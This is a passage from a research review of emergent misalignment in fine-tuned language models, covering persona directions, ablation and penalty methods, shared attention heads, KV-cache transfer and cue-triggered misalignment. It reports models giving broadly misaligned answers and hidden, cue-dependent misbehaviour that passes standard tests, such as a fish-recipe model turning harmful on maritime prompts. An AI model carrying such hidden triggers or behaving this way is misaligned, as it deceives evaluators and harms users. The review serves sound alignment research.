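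Removing the subspace from the weight gradient did nothing. That intervention prevents the trained matrices from changing what they write along the persona directions, but other changes to their output can alter the input to later layers, whose original weights then write along those directions. A fine-tune can therefore amplify a representation even when its weight changes don't write along that representation's directions.

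Editing the weights after training also failed, probably for a similar reason. In one of three attempts, Nadaf edited six of the original model's weight matrices so that they could no longer write to the persona subspace. He then injected the persona direction at increasing strengths and measured how much more probable a misaligned answer became relative to an aligned one. The edited model responded at the same injection strength as the unedited one. When he extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to remove. In another attempt, he subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. That component made up only about 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment. All three edits relied on the assumption that directions in the activations correspond directly to directions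 in the weights, and he judged them by probabilities without generating any answers, so they do not show that every weight edit would fail.

The evidence is weaker on *why* fine-tuning activates the persona. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the user requests the code for teaching. Nadaf compared this educational framing with the ordinary one on identical code. The first training step moved the model further towards misaligned answers under the ordinary framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement common to both. After 375 steps, the models trained with the educational framing gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others. If the persona is an inference about the writer's intent, the educational models should have given fewer misaligned answers.

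### Can the narrow behaviour survive?

Removing the subspace during training eliminated the bad financial advice as well as the broad misalignment. The share of answers to financial questions that counted as following the training fell from 90% to zero. This result bears on whether value representations merge. If bad financial advice is one application of a general disposition, blocking the disposition should block the advice, whereas a model that can learn a habit bound to finance should learn the bad advice anyway.

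Nadaf's measurement can't distinguish between them. He counted an answer as bad financial advice if it scored low enough on the same alignment scale he used for broad misalignment, so anything that makes the model generally better behaved will automatically reduce the narrow score. The removal may also have prevented the model from representing a reckless person at all, and he did not test whether it could still play one on request.

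Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, obtained a different result with a gentler intervention. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and selected 20 SAE features by steering tests like those of Wang and colleagues. They then started again from the original model and penalized changes in those features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ·max(0, z − z₀)²,

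where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength. Features that fall with misalignment have the reverse penalty, and the training can change everything else freely.

Blocking the 20 features from finance also worked when the researchers trained the model on bad data from other domains. On average across six domains, broad misalignment fell by 93%, while success at giving the bad answers the training was meant to teach fell by only about 4%. The proportion of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. So the different fine-tunes had relied on some of the same features to become broadly misaligned, but the model could learn each narrow behaviour without strengthening them. The narrow behaviour looks bound to its context, at least when these features are blocked.

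One possible reason for the difference from Nadaf's result is z₀. The original model already represents recklessness to some degree when it reads reckless advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty leaves that baseline intact and discourages only increases above it, while Nadaf's projection removes everything along the subspace. The teams also used different models and different measures of the narrow behaviour.

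When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several passes through the data, broad misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It returned even when they froze all the layers after the penalized one, so changes in those layers can't fully explain it. They then found other features in the same layer that could now steer the model towards misalignment, and penalizing these too kept the rate of misalignment lower. Fine-tuning can apparently produce broad misalignment through more than one set of directions. Nadaf's projection held up better, with almost no misaligned answers after a second pass, but he did not train for longer.

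Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also separated broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour of writing insecure code. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while removing a single persona direction, found by comparing misaligned and aligned answers. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, not much less than the 10.4% with the random direction. Each figure comes from one training run.

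Drake and Eberstadt also found that a model can learn the narrow task without the persona. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can change. After rank-1 fine-tuning on insecure code, 10.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% when they trained all the weights, which also moved activations slightly away from the persona. They suggest that a fine-tune with little capacity uses the persona as a shortcut, while one with more capacity can learn a separate solution for code.

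This does not hold for all data, since bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned even when all the weights were trainable. Opposing the persona can also backfire. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that advice, subtracting a multiple of the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%. Subtraction pushes the activation along that direction below its usual level, which training can then compensate for, whereas projection only sets it to zero. The result mirrors Anthropic's finding that steering a model towards a bad trait during training can prevent it from learning the trait.

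### Directions from other fine-tunes

If several fine-tunes use the same representation, a direction taken from one should work in another. Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The direction transferred, but the effect was small. With it added, 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

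Removing a direction transferred worse between models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in an Olmo model, ablating the insecure-code direction increased the misalignment caused by medical advice. If both kinds of training had made the models depend on the same direction, ablating either version of it should have reduced misalignment.

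The geometry of the persona directions also suggests that the sharing is partial. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from code, medical, financial and sports data after whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that the directions in which they always vary most do not dominate. Cosine similarities between datasets ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between runs explains little of the difference between datasets.

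Nadaf seems to have found the opposite. He measured how medical, financial and sports fine-tunes had shifted the model's activations, subtracted what the shifts had in common with a general drift, and still found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. But he did not whiten the activations. Whitening can make a large difference; it reduced the cosine between Drake and Eberstadt's financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The studies also differ in model size and training method, and Nadaf compared whole shifts while Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned answers with aligned ones. The 0.90 therefore can't yet be treated as a measure of how much the fine-tunes depend on the same thing.

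### Interchangeable attention heads

Two models could have similar directions but compute them with different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, by Haseeb and Tahir, looks for common components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. The researchers tested attention heads, the parallel units in a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They substituted each of 368 heads into the original model in turn and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards a misalignment direction.

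Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads, the expected number common to all three would be 5³/368², or about 0.001. As with overlapping subspaces, chance is a weak baseline, because some heads may respond to almost any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads for several harmless fine-tunes would give a better baseline.

The researchers then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned model with those from the original model. They compared this with replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers.

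| Training data | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads did not make the answers less coherent. The effect is large for finance and sports but modest for medicine. However, all these percentages come from only nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each.

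To test whether the three common heads are interchangeable, the researchers moved their outputs from one misaligned model to another. Let S be how much more probable a model finds a prepared misaligned answer than an aligned one. The share of the heads' effect that a donor model restores is

(S with the donor's heads − S with the original's heads) / (S with the model's own heads − S with the original's heads).

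A value of 1 means that the donor's heads work as well as the model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. Financial and sports heads were almost perfect substitutes for each other. This test used the same nine prompts. The medical model wrote all the prepared answers, which may have favoured its way of responding.

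The researchers acknowledge that the heads may only pass on a difference that arose earlier. Since all three models started from the same weights, the simplest explanation is that these heads already carried information about persona in the original model and each fine-tune changed what they carried. The fine-tunes would then have recruited shared components. The maze network also used the same components for the cheese and the corner, and the mouse still pursued two goals.

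### Transplanting what a model has read

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) moved a larger part of the computation between models. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in a KV cache, which attention uses whenever the model generates a later token. Loos and Eberle had a fine-tuned model read the prompt, then gave its cache to the original model, which wrote the answer. They also did the reverse. They tested 12 kinds of fine-tuning on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, including one from the Llama family.

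Misalignment largely transferred with the cache. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none, but its rate rose to 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. Giving the fine-tuned model the original's cache mostly removed the misalignment. Habits such as always replying in German also largely transferred with the cache, while skills such as converting Hungarian spelling to pronunciation mostly stayed with the fine-tuned weights.

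Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning acts like a learned steering vector that activates behaviour the original model can already express. This supports recruitment without relying on any particular direction or SAE feature. The evidence is less clear for heavier training, because the models seemed to depend less on their caches when the researchers used higher learning rates or trained all the weights.

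The position of the change in the prompt may also help explain why the misbehaviour is so broad. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. Replacing the cache for the user's question usually made little difference. A model that encodes "answer recklessly" at tokens found in every conversation can be reckless in almost any context. If it did so only at words like "dose" or "investment", its recklessness would be context-bound, even though the underlying representation could be identical.

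### Similar changes in the weights

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, a 2025 paper, compares the weight changes that different harmful datasets produce. The changes had relatively high cosine similarities and lay in overlapping subspaces. The researchers also interpolated between fine-tuned models. If W_A and W_B are the weights of models trained on two narrow tasks, an interpolated model has weights

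(1 − t)·W_A + t·W_B,

with t between 0 and 1. These intermediate models remained coherent and broadly misaligned. Had the two fine-tunes found incompatible solutions, one would expect a mixture of their weights to work badly. The researchers conclude that different narrow tasks discover the same set of directions in the weights.

Solutions from separate training runs remain separate even when they are similar. Training one model on several things at once and seeing whether they interact is a more informative test of whether values merge. Nadaf did something like this by training a model on a fixed amount of bad data divided among the four domains. He compared it with a model made by adding together the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes. Joint training increased the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 units, while adding the weight changes increased it by 116. Training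 on a mixture of harmless data from four domains increased it by 115.

The extra 12 or 13 units might come from an interaction between the domains, in which each bad example reinforces a common disposition. But the effect reversed when Nadaf also accounted for how probable the aligned answers had become, with joint training scoring lower than the added weight changes. Misaligned answers were more frequent after training on four domains (26.9%) than after training on one (15.4%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

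### The missing test on distinct values

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models, and the closest matches between fine-tunes came from models that started at the same checkpoint. Shared starting weights make separate fine-tunes more likely to use the same heads and directions. The medical, financial and sports datasets were also alike. The same team released all three, and each shows an assistant giving bad advice to someone who asked for help. One representation of a careless adviser would work for all of them, but it would be little evidence of how models represent values as different as kindness and thrift, which can favor opposite actions.

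None of the studies applied the asymmetric ablation test to several distinct values. Nadaf removed a general representation, but had no separate directions for the values that might depend on it. Drake and Eberstadt removed directions specific to particular datasets, but did not compare them with a general direction in the same model. Testing the company's model would mean removing the kindness, thrift and suspected general directions one at a time, before and after the refund training, and measuring how each removal affects refunds and bargaining, which makes twelve measurements in all.

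## Tests of whether the shared direction holds across datasets and prompts

The three bad-advice datasets share both a conversational format and a kind of harm. Whatever the models trained on them have in common might therefore represent a bad character, or only harmful answers in this kind of conversation. To find out which, researchers have changed the format of the training data and tested fine-tuned models on prompts that resemble that data to different degrees.

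### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Mingxuan Li and colleagues asked whether the original model's activations predict where a fine-tuned model will misbehave. They made 12 misaligned models by fine-tuning six originals, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They tested these models on 822 user messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. A small model with an evil system prompt had already given a harmful answer to every message, which showed that each one could be answered harmfully.

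For each message, the researchers took the original model's activation x at the last token and computed

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ),

where μ is the average activation on the training prompts. They sorted the messages by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with how evil GPT-5.4 judged the fine-tuned model's answers to be. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders, was −0.73. The further a message lay from the training data, the less evil the answers were. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby messages were not simply the ones that any model answers badly.

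The figure of −0.73 describes a trend across groups, and predictions for a single message would be worse. It also comes from the best layer for each model, although the trend appears in many other layers. The trend could also arise because open-ended messages, such as "write me a poem", leave more room to answer badly than messages such as "translate this sentence". Open-ended messages did lie closer to the three advice datasets, but they did not lie closer to the insecure code, and distance predicted misbehaviour for that dataset too.

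Distance also leaves much of the variation in misbehaviour unexplained. When Li and colleagues appended random tokens to eight standard questions, the evilness scores for a question spread over 51 to 74 points out of 100 on average, and distance predicted almost none of this variation. They then used regression to find the direction in the original model's activations that best predicted the fine-tuned model's evilness. Scores along this direction correlated with the effect of the extra tokens at 0.53 to 0.75. The original model's activations evidently contain a good deal of information about where misbehaviour will appear, and distance captures only part of it.

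Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models given an evil system prompt. Across 2,000 unfiltered messages, the average correlation between distance from the training data and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the prompt. But the correlation with the prompt varied widely between models. It was 0.69 in Gemma, where the persona was more evil farther from the training data, and −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning.

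Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest misalignment features in Gemma 2 had quite different effects on the same prompt, which is a reason to doubt that a single persona explains everything. One produced fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another produced rigid rules about gender, and the third produced calls for mass mobilization.

The distance effect itself is compatible with one general direction, as a single linear layer shows. Suppose the layer computes Wx, and one step of gradient descent on training prompts x₁, x₂ and so on changes its weights by

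ΔW = −η(g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + …),

where η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on prompt i. On a new prompt h, the output then changes by

ΔW·h = −η[(x₁·h)g₁ + (x₂·h)g₂ + …].

If every training example pushes the output along the same direction g, the output on every new prompt also moves along g, by an amount that depends on how similar the prompt is to the training prompts. Misbehaviour would therefore fade with distance from the training prompts even though one direction produced all of it. This distance effect is evidence of a gradual gate in the two-by-two table of sharing and gating, but it is little evidence of whether the representation behind the gate is shared.

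### Directions from advice and from code

According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues argued that models made misaligned by different datasets converge on one direction. The cosine similarities between the models' directions were mostly above 0.8, and researchers could use the direction to induce or reduce misalignment. Nadaf points out that all the models were low-rank fine-tunes of a single released checkpoint. Li and colleagues suspected that the format of the data also mattered.

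The researchers first rewrote datasets in a different format while trying to keep the content. For example, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to give blood became a request to complete a function, and the bad advice became the code that decided who was eligible. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, but training on them also causes emergent misalignment. They also turned the insecure code into answers to requests for advice. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

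The rewriting may have changed more than the format. Li and colleagues print an example of the insecure code rewritten as advice, in which the assistant points out the security flaw instead of hiding it and dismisses fixing it as fussiness. A reader can infer much more about the assistant's character from that answer. Some of the difference between formats could therefore come from how openly the assistant behaves badly.

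The researchers then extracted a misalignment direction from each model by subtracting average activations, and compared the directions across all layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
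| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions for bad medical advice and a taste for bad recorder music are as similar as the directions for the two kinds of bad advice, even though the medical advice and the musical taste have little in common except a conversational format. Rewriting the tastes as code removes the similarity.

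Li and colleagues also tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. They conclude that a convergent direction may not exist across all settings, and that emergent misalignment should be studied in relation to its training data.

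### What a low cosine leaves open

These results show that two misaligned models don't always have nearly the same mean-difference direction. The models may still misbehave for the same reason, because such a direction may also reflect the format. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found attention heads common to three models trained on advice, but notes that its directions may also encode content or style.

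When models are fine-tuned on insecure code, a test for misalignment can end up measuring mostly the format of their answers. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and computed a direction by subtracting the original models' activations from those of the fine-tuned ones. He counted an answer to a non-coding question as misaligned if it contained code or referred to insecure coding. By that measure, subtracting the direction corrected 21 to 51 of 115 answers. But the direction might only affect whether a model writes code in reply to ordinary questions, and have nothing to do with its character.

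In Syed's own control, fine-tuning on secure code produced no detectable direction, which is evidence against a pure format effect. But that result needs repeating, because a measured change of exactly zero is surprising after training on a full dataset.

Even simple concepts can have different directions in different prompt formats. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations between words, such as opposites, in models from the Llama and Qwen families. They built vectors for each relation by adding up the outputs of the attention heads that most affected the model's answers. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to the vector from multiple-choice questions. Adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites to an open-ended prompt mostly made Llama more likely to write an opening bracket.

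Another set of heads responded to each relation similarly across formats. A vector built from these heads on multiple-choice questions did make Llama more likely to give "sweet" as the opposite of "salty". So the model had a general representation of opposites that comparing the first set of vectors would have missed. A similar comparison could miss a general representation of a misaligned persona. But the format-bound heads had the largest effect on the answers, and a general representation with little influence would not amount to a general value.

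A low cosine can also conceal a substantial common component. Suppose each misalignment direction consists of a persona component, a format component and an unrelated remainder, all perpendicular. Suppose too that the format component points one way for advice and the opposite way for code. If the persona carries a share P of the squared length and the format a share F, then

cosine within a format = P + F, and cosine between formats = P − F.

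With P = 0.34 and F = 0.46, this model gives the cosines of 0.80 and −0.12 that Li and colleagues measured in Qwen. A third of each direction would then be common to both formats, despite the negative cosine. The model is too simple, because it allows a cosine of at most 0.08 between the medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code, but the measured cosine was 0.46. Subject matter must also affect the cosine. Still, the model shows that the cosines alone cannot rule out a shared persona.

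In Wang and colleagues' study, the toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after training on either bad advice or insecure code, which is some evidence for a shared component. Such a component would add little to the cosine between two directions if it were a small part of each. If it accounted for 10% of the squared length of both, and the remainders were orthogonal, the cosine would be 0.10. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variance in concept directions to real differences in how a concept appears across contexts, which a single vector cannot capture. Comparing subspaces would therefore be fairer than comparing single directions.

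Noise could also explain these results, but only if it were severe. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that insecure code causes emergent misalignment in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families only in versions specialised for coding. If a model rarely gives misaligned answers, there are few to average, so its direction will be unreliable. But if the true cosine between the financial and code directions in Olmo were 0.77, and the financial direction were exact, the estimated code direction would need a cosine of only 0.23 with its true value to produce the measured 0.18. Drake and Eberstadt's code directions were far more reproducible than that.

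The ablation result could mean the opposite of what Li and colleagues infer, because ablation reduces the activation along a direction only if that activation was positive. If the medical model's activation along the code direction is normally −5, ablation raises it to zero, which has the same effect as steering the model 5 units towards misalignment. The rise to 15.28% would then show that the code direction does cause misalignment in the medical model. Steering the medical model both ways along the code direction would show which reading is right.

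They also did not compare the ablation with removing a random direction. This comparison matters because, in Syed's experiments, directions transferred between model families suppressed the behaviour in half of the pairs, but random or perpendicular directions worked about as well.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need models that misbehave equally often after training on each format, and two estimates of every direction from separate answers. They would also need to fine-tune a model on harmless data in each format to subtract the effect of the format alone. Alternatively, they could build a direction for the format itself and remove it before comparing. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes twelve such controls, one of which contrasts a request to rate the statement "I keep my desk tidy" with a plain sentence about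 a tidy desk.

Such controls can themselves affect behavior. In that study, a direction for producing large quantities, built without any mention of risk, changed the models' risk-taking more than the direction for risk did. A code-format direction might also influence misalignment, in which case removing it would remove part of what the researchers wanted to compare. They could avoid this problem with a causal test in which they build a persona direction from several formats, ablate it in a model trained on a format they left out, and compare the effect with that of ablating a random direction.

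### Misalignment that needs a cue

If misbehaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data, a misaligned model could pass any test that differs enough from that data. *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, shows that this happens and that common remedies for emergent misalignment can cause it.

One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and was as accurate as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the user wanted to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", the rate was 4.3%.

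The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Without the prompt, the helpful conversations almost eliminated misalignment, and GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the prompt, the rate was 25.0% at that share and only slightly lower, 22.3%, when 20% of the data was insecure code.

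Good training *after* the bad training worked much better. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, so the model's behavior still depended somewhat on context.

Another remedy changes how the bad examples can be interpreted, for instance by having the user request the insecure code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on such requests. When they added a similar statement about class materials to the test questions, the misalignment rate rose from nearly zero to 7.1%. The same statement had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

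Inoculation prompting takes this approach further by adding an instruction that calls for the bad behaviour to every training example. If the instruction already tells the model to be malicious, training should be less likely to make it malicious by default. The researchers tried this on 90 answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in a distinctive format, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of them did so in no more than 1% of answers. Repeating the instruction in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters often made them call themselves Hitler.

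Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces the training loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to features of the context. Good examples from other contexts raise the loss for a model that is malicious everywhere, because it predicts them badly, but not for one that is malicious only around fish. Adding ordinary conversations to the refund training could therefore leave the company's model with a new general value that is harder to find.

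The cue triggers broad misbehaviour. Poisoned fish recipes contain nothing about how to respond to boredom, so the fish model was not just repeating a habit from its training. Words about the sea may activate the same toxic persona that other kinds of fine-tuning activate in all contexts, or fine-tuning may have built a separate malicious character for maritime conversations. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these two explanations, which are the left-hand cells of the two-by-two table.

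The researchers cite evidence that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, which they take as support for two separable components. But narrow misalignment is confined to one task, whereas the fish model misbehaves broadly once a cue is present. To distinguish the explanations, one could measure how strongly the toxic persona's direction activates on matched questions about road trips and fishing trips, then ablate it on the fishing questions. If the direction activates only on the fishing questions, and ablating it makes the answers harmless, the cue controls whether a shared representation activates.

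### Reading the state that a cue produces

Some studies have measured conditional misalignment inside models, but none includes that ablation. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

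The researchers tried many other system prompts and recorded the activation just before the model began its answer. Prompts restored more misbehaviour when this activation was closer to its average on the training examples. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Misbehaviour correlated less strongly with how similar a prompt's wording was to the inoculation prompt, as measured by a separate text-embedding model (0.67 and 0.51).

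Internal similarity had a much larger advantage over similarity of wording when the researchers trained models on a harmless habit, answering entirely in capital letters, with a prompt that asked for capitals. Internal similarity predicted the return of capitals with correlations of at least 0.90, while similarity of wording had a slightly negative correlation. A cue's effect evidently depends more on the state it produces in the model than on its words.

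It is not known whether the activation at that point includes the cue, the persona that the cue activates, or both. Some of the system prompts explicitly asked for bad advice, which would tend to produce both an activation like the one in training and a bad answer. Kwon and colleagues describe their results as correlational and do not claim that the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

It can be hard to confine a behaviour to its intended cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie bad behaviour to a newly invented token that marks a quarantined setting, and reports that the behaviour could still appear without the token. Negating the instruction or replacing the token with English synonyms often produced misaligned answers too, although the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

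Training can remove a model's response to a cue. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained three inoculated models to answer prompts containing the inoculation instruction as they would have answered without it. Misalignment under the instruction fell to nearly zero, and paraphrases of the instruction also stopped triggering it. This could mean that the cue no longer activates a malicious persona, or that the persona still becomes active but no longer affects the answer. Measuring the persona direction under the old cue would distinguish the two.

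### How training and test prompts shift together

Fine-tuning can also spread misbehaviour to a new context without any general representation of being bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, gives three examples. In the first, the researchers trained models on questions about animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal, and tested them on questions about fairness between people. In the second, they trained models to recommend keeping or sharing research data and tested them on the private data of app users. In the third, they trained models on factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and asked them about human safety.

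Every training answer was appropriate in its own context, but the share of misaligned answers about gender rose from 0.6–3.4% in the four original models to 29–51% after training. The share never exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so the models had learned specific habits that they applied too widely.

Their internal directions fit this description. The misalignment directions for gender, privacy and safety were nearly perpendicular, and Bakman and colleagues contrast this with the cosine similarities above 0.8 in the 2025 paper. The comparison is not quite fair, because models trained on reckless medical and financial advice could both be representing a reckless adviser, whereas preferring one sex and retaining data suggest no obvious shared character. Still, the result shows that misbehaviour can spread to new contexts while the directions behind it stay separate.

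To explain the spread, the researchers measured how fine-tuning shifted the activation at the last token of each question. In the original models, activations on the test questions resembled those on the training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. The researchers also averaged the shift over the training questions and added it to the original model's activations on the test questions. This caused misaligned answers too, more than adding a random vector did. The linear-layer argument predicts these results, since similar inputs receive similar changes.

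They then tested whether the initial similarity was a cause of the misalignment. During fine-tuning, they subtracted a multiple of the average test-question activation from the activations on training questions, so that the model learned the new behaviour in a state less like the one test questions produce. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. The models also learned the training answers slightly less well (a final loss of 1.32, compared with 0.94 in normal fine-tuning), which might account for some of the improvement.

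When the researchers added 50 good answers about private data to the 1,000 training examples, the privacy problem fell to its original level. Adding up to 4,000 examples of general safety training did not reliably reduce it. General safety training would probably have helped more if a general value had been at fault.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* contains similar measurements for emergent misalignment itself. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code and measured how the activations on training and test prompts changed. They applied PCA to the changes on training prompts, then tried to reconstruct each test prompt's change x from the results:

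x̂ = μ + [(x − μ)·v₁]v₁ + … + [(x − μ)·vₖ]vₖ,

where μ is the average change on training prompts and v₁ to vₖ are the first k components. With 128 components, the reconstruction had a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true change at the last token. Those components are a small part of a 5,120-dimensional space, so fine-tuning does move training and test prompts in related ways.

How well the researchers could reconstruct the change for a given test prompt depended on the original model. They measured how much of each test prompt's activation before fine-tuning lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At the middle layer they studied, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the final layer, it accounted for only 26%. The original model's activations on a test prompt also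 predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Like the distance effect, this suggests that the original model's representations largely determine how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread.

Similar changes are not necessarily harmful. A model that learned to give *good* financial advice would probably also change in similar ways on similar prompts, but Zhang and colleagues did not include such a model when they compared changes in activations. They also analyzed all changes together, without isolating any persona direction.

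Their measurements do suggest that fine-tuning makes more than one uniform change. The reconstruction starts with μ, the average change on the training prompts, and then adds components. If every prompt had moved along a single common direction, μ alone would have matched the test prompts' changes almost perfectly. Instead, at the last token, the match improved steadily as the researchers increased the number of components from 1 to 128. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the model in many related ways, and a shared persona could be one of them.

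## Training on one value at a time

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case because it changes behaviour so much, but it is narrow. A model can probably adopt a ready-made bad character much more easily than it can combine two good values that have so far guided it in different situations. Shard theory and value systematization differ on that harder case. Studying it requires training models on many ordinary values, one at a time, and checking how each model's other values change.

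In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained on one value at a time. They used the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave, and reduced it to 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, respecting a user's chosen approach and being considerate towards third parties.

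### One model for each value

The researchers had enough data on 49 of the values to train four base models on each value in two ways. The models came from the Olmo and Qwen families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learned to imitate 5,000 synthetic answers that put one value above everything else. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learned from 4,000 pairs of answers per value, taken from public datasets. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, and training made the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

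To test the trained models, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios that each set two of the 66 values against each other. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune his roses before a frost. The conflict seems to be between answering directly and admitting uncertainty. A judge model scored how well each answer followed each value. A model's adherence to a value is its average score for that value, from 0 to 1, across all the scenarios that involve it.

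Suppose adherence to a value is a before training and a′ afterwards. The generalization score is then

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if adherence rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

If training on honest feedback raises adherence to considerateness from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If adherence falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the model has lost a quarter of its initial adherence, and the score is −0.25. With 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, the scores for each combination of model and method form a 49 by 66 matrix.

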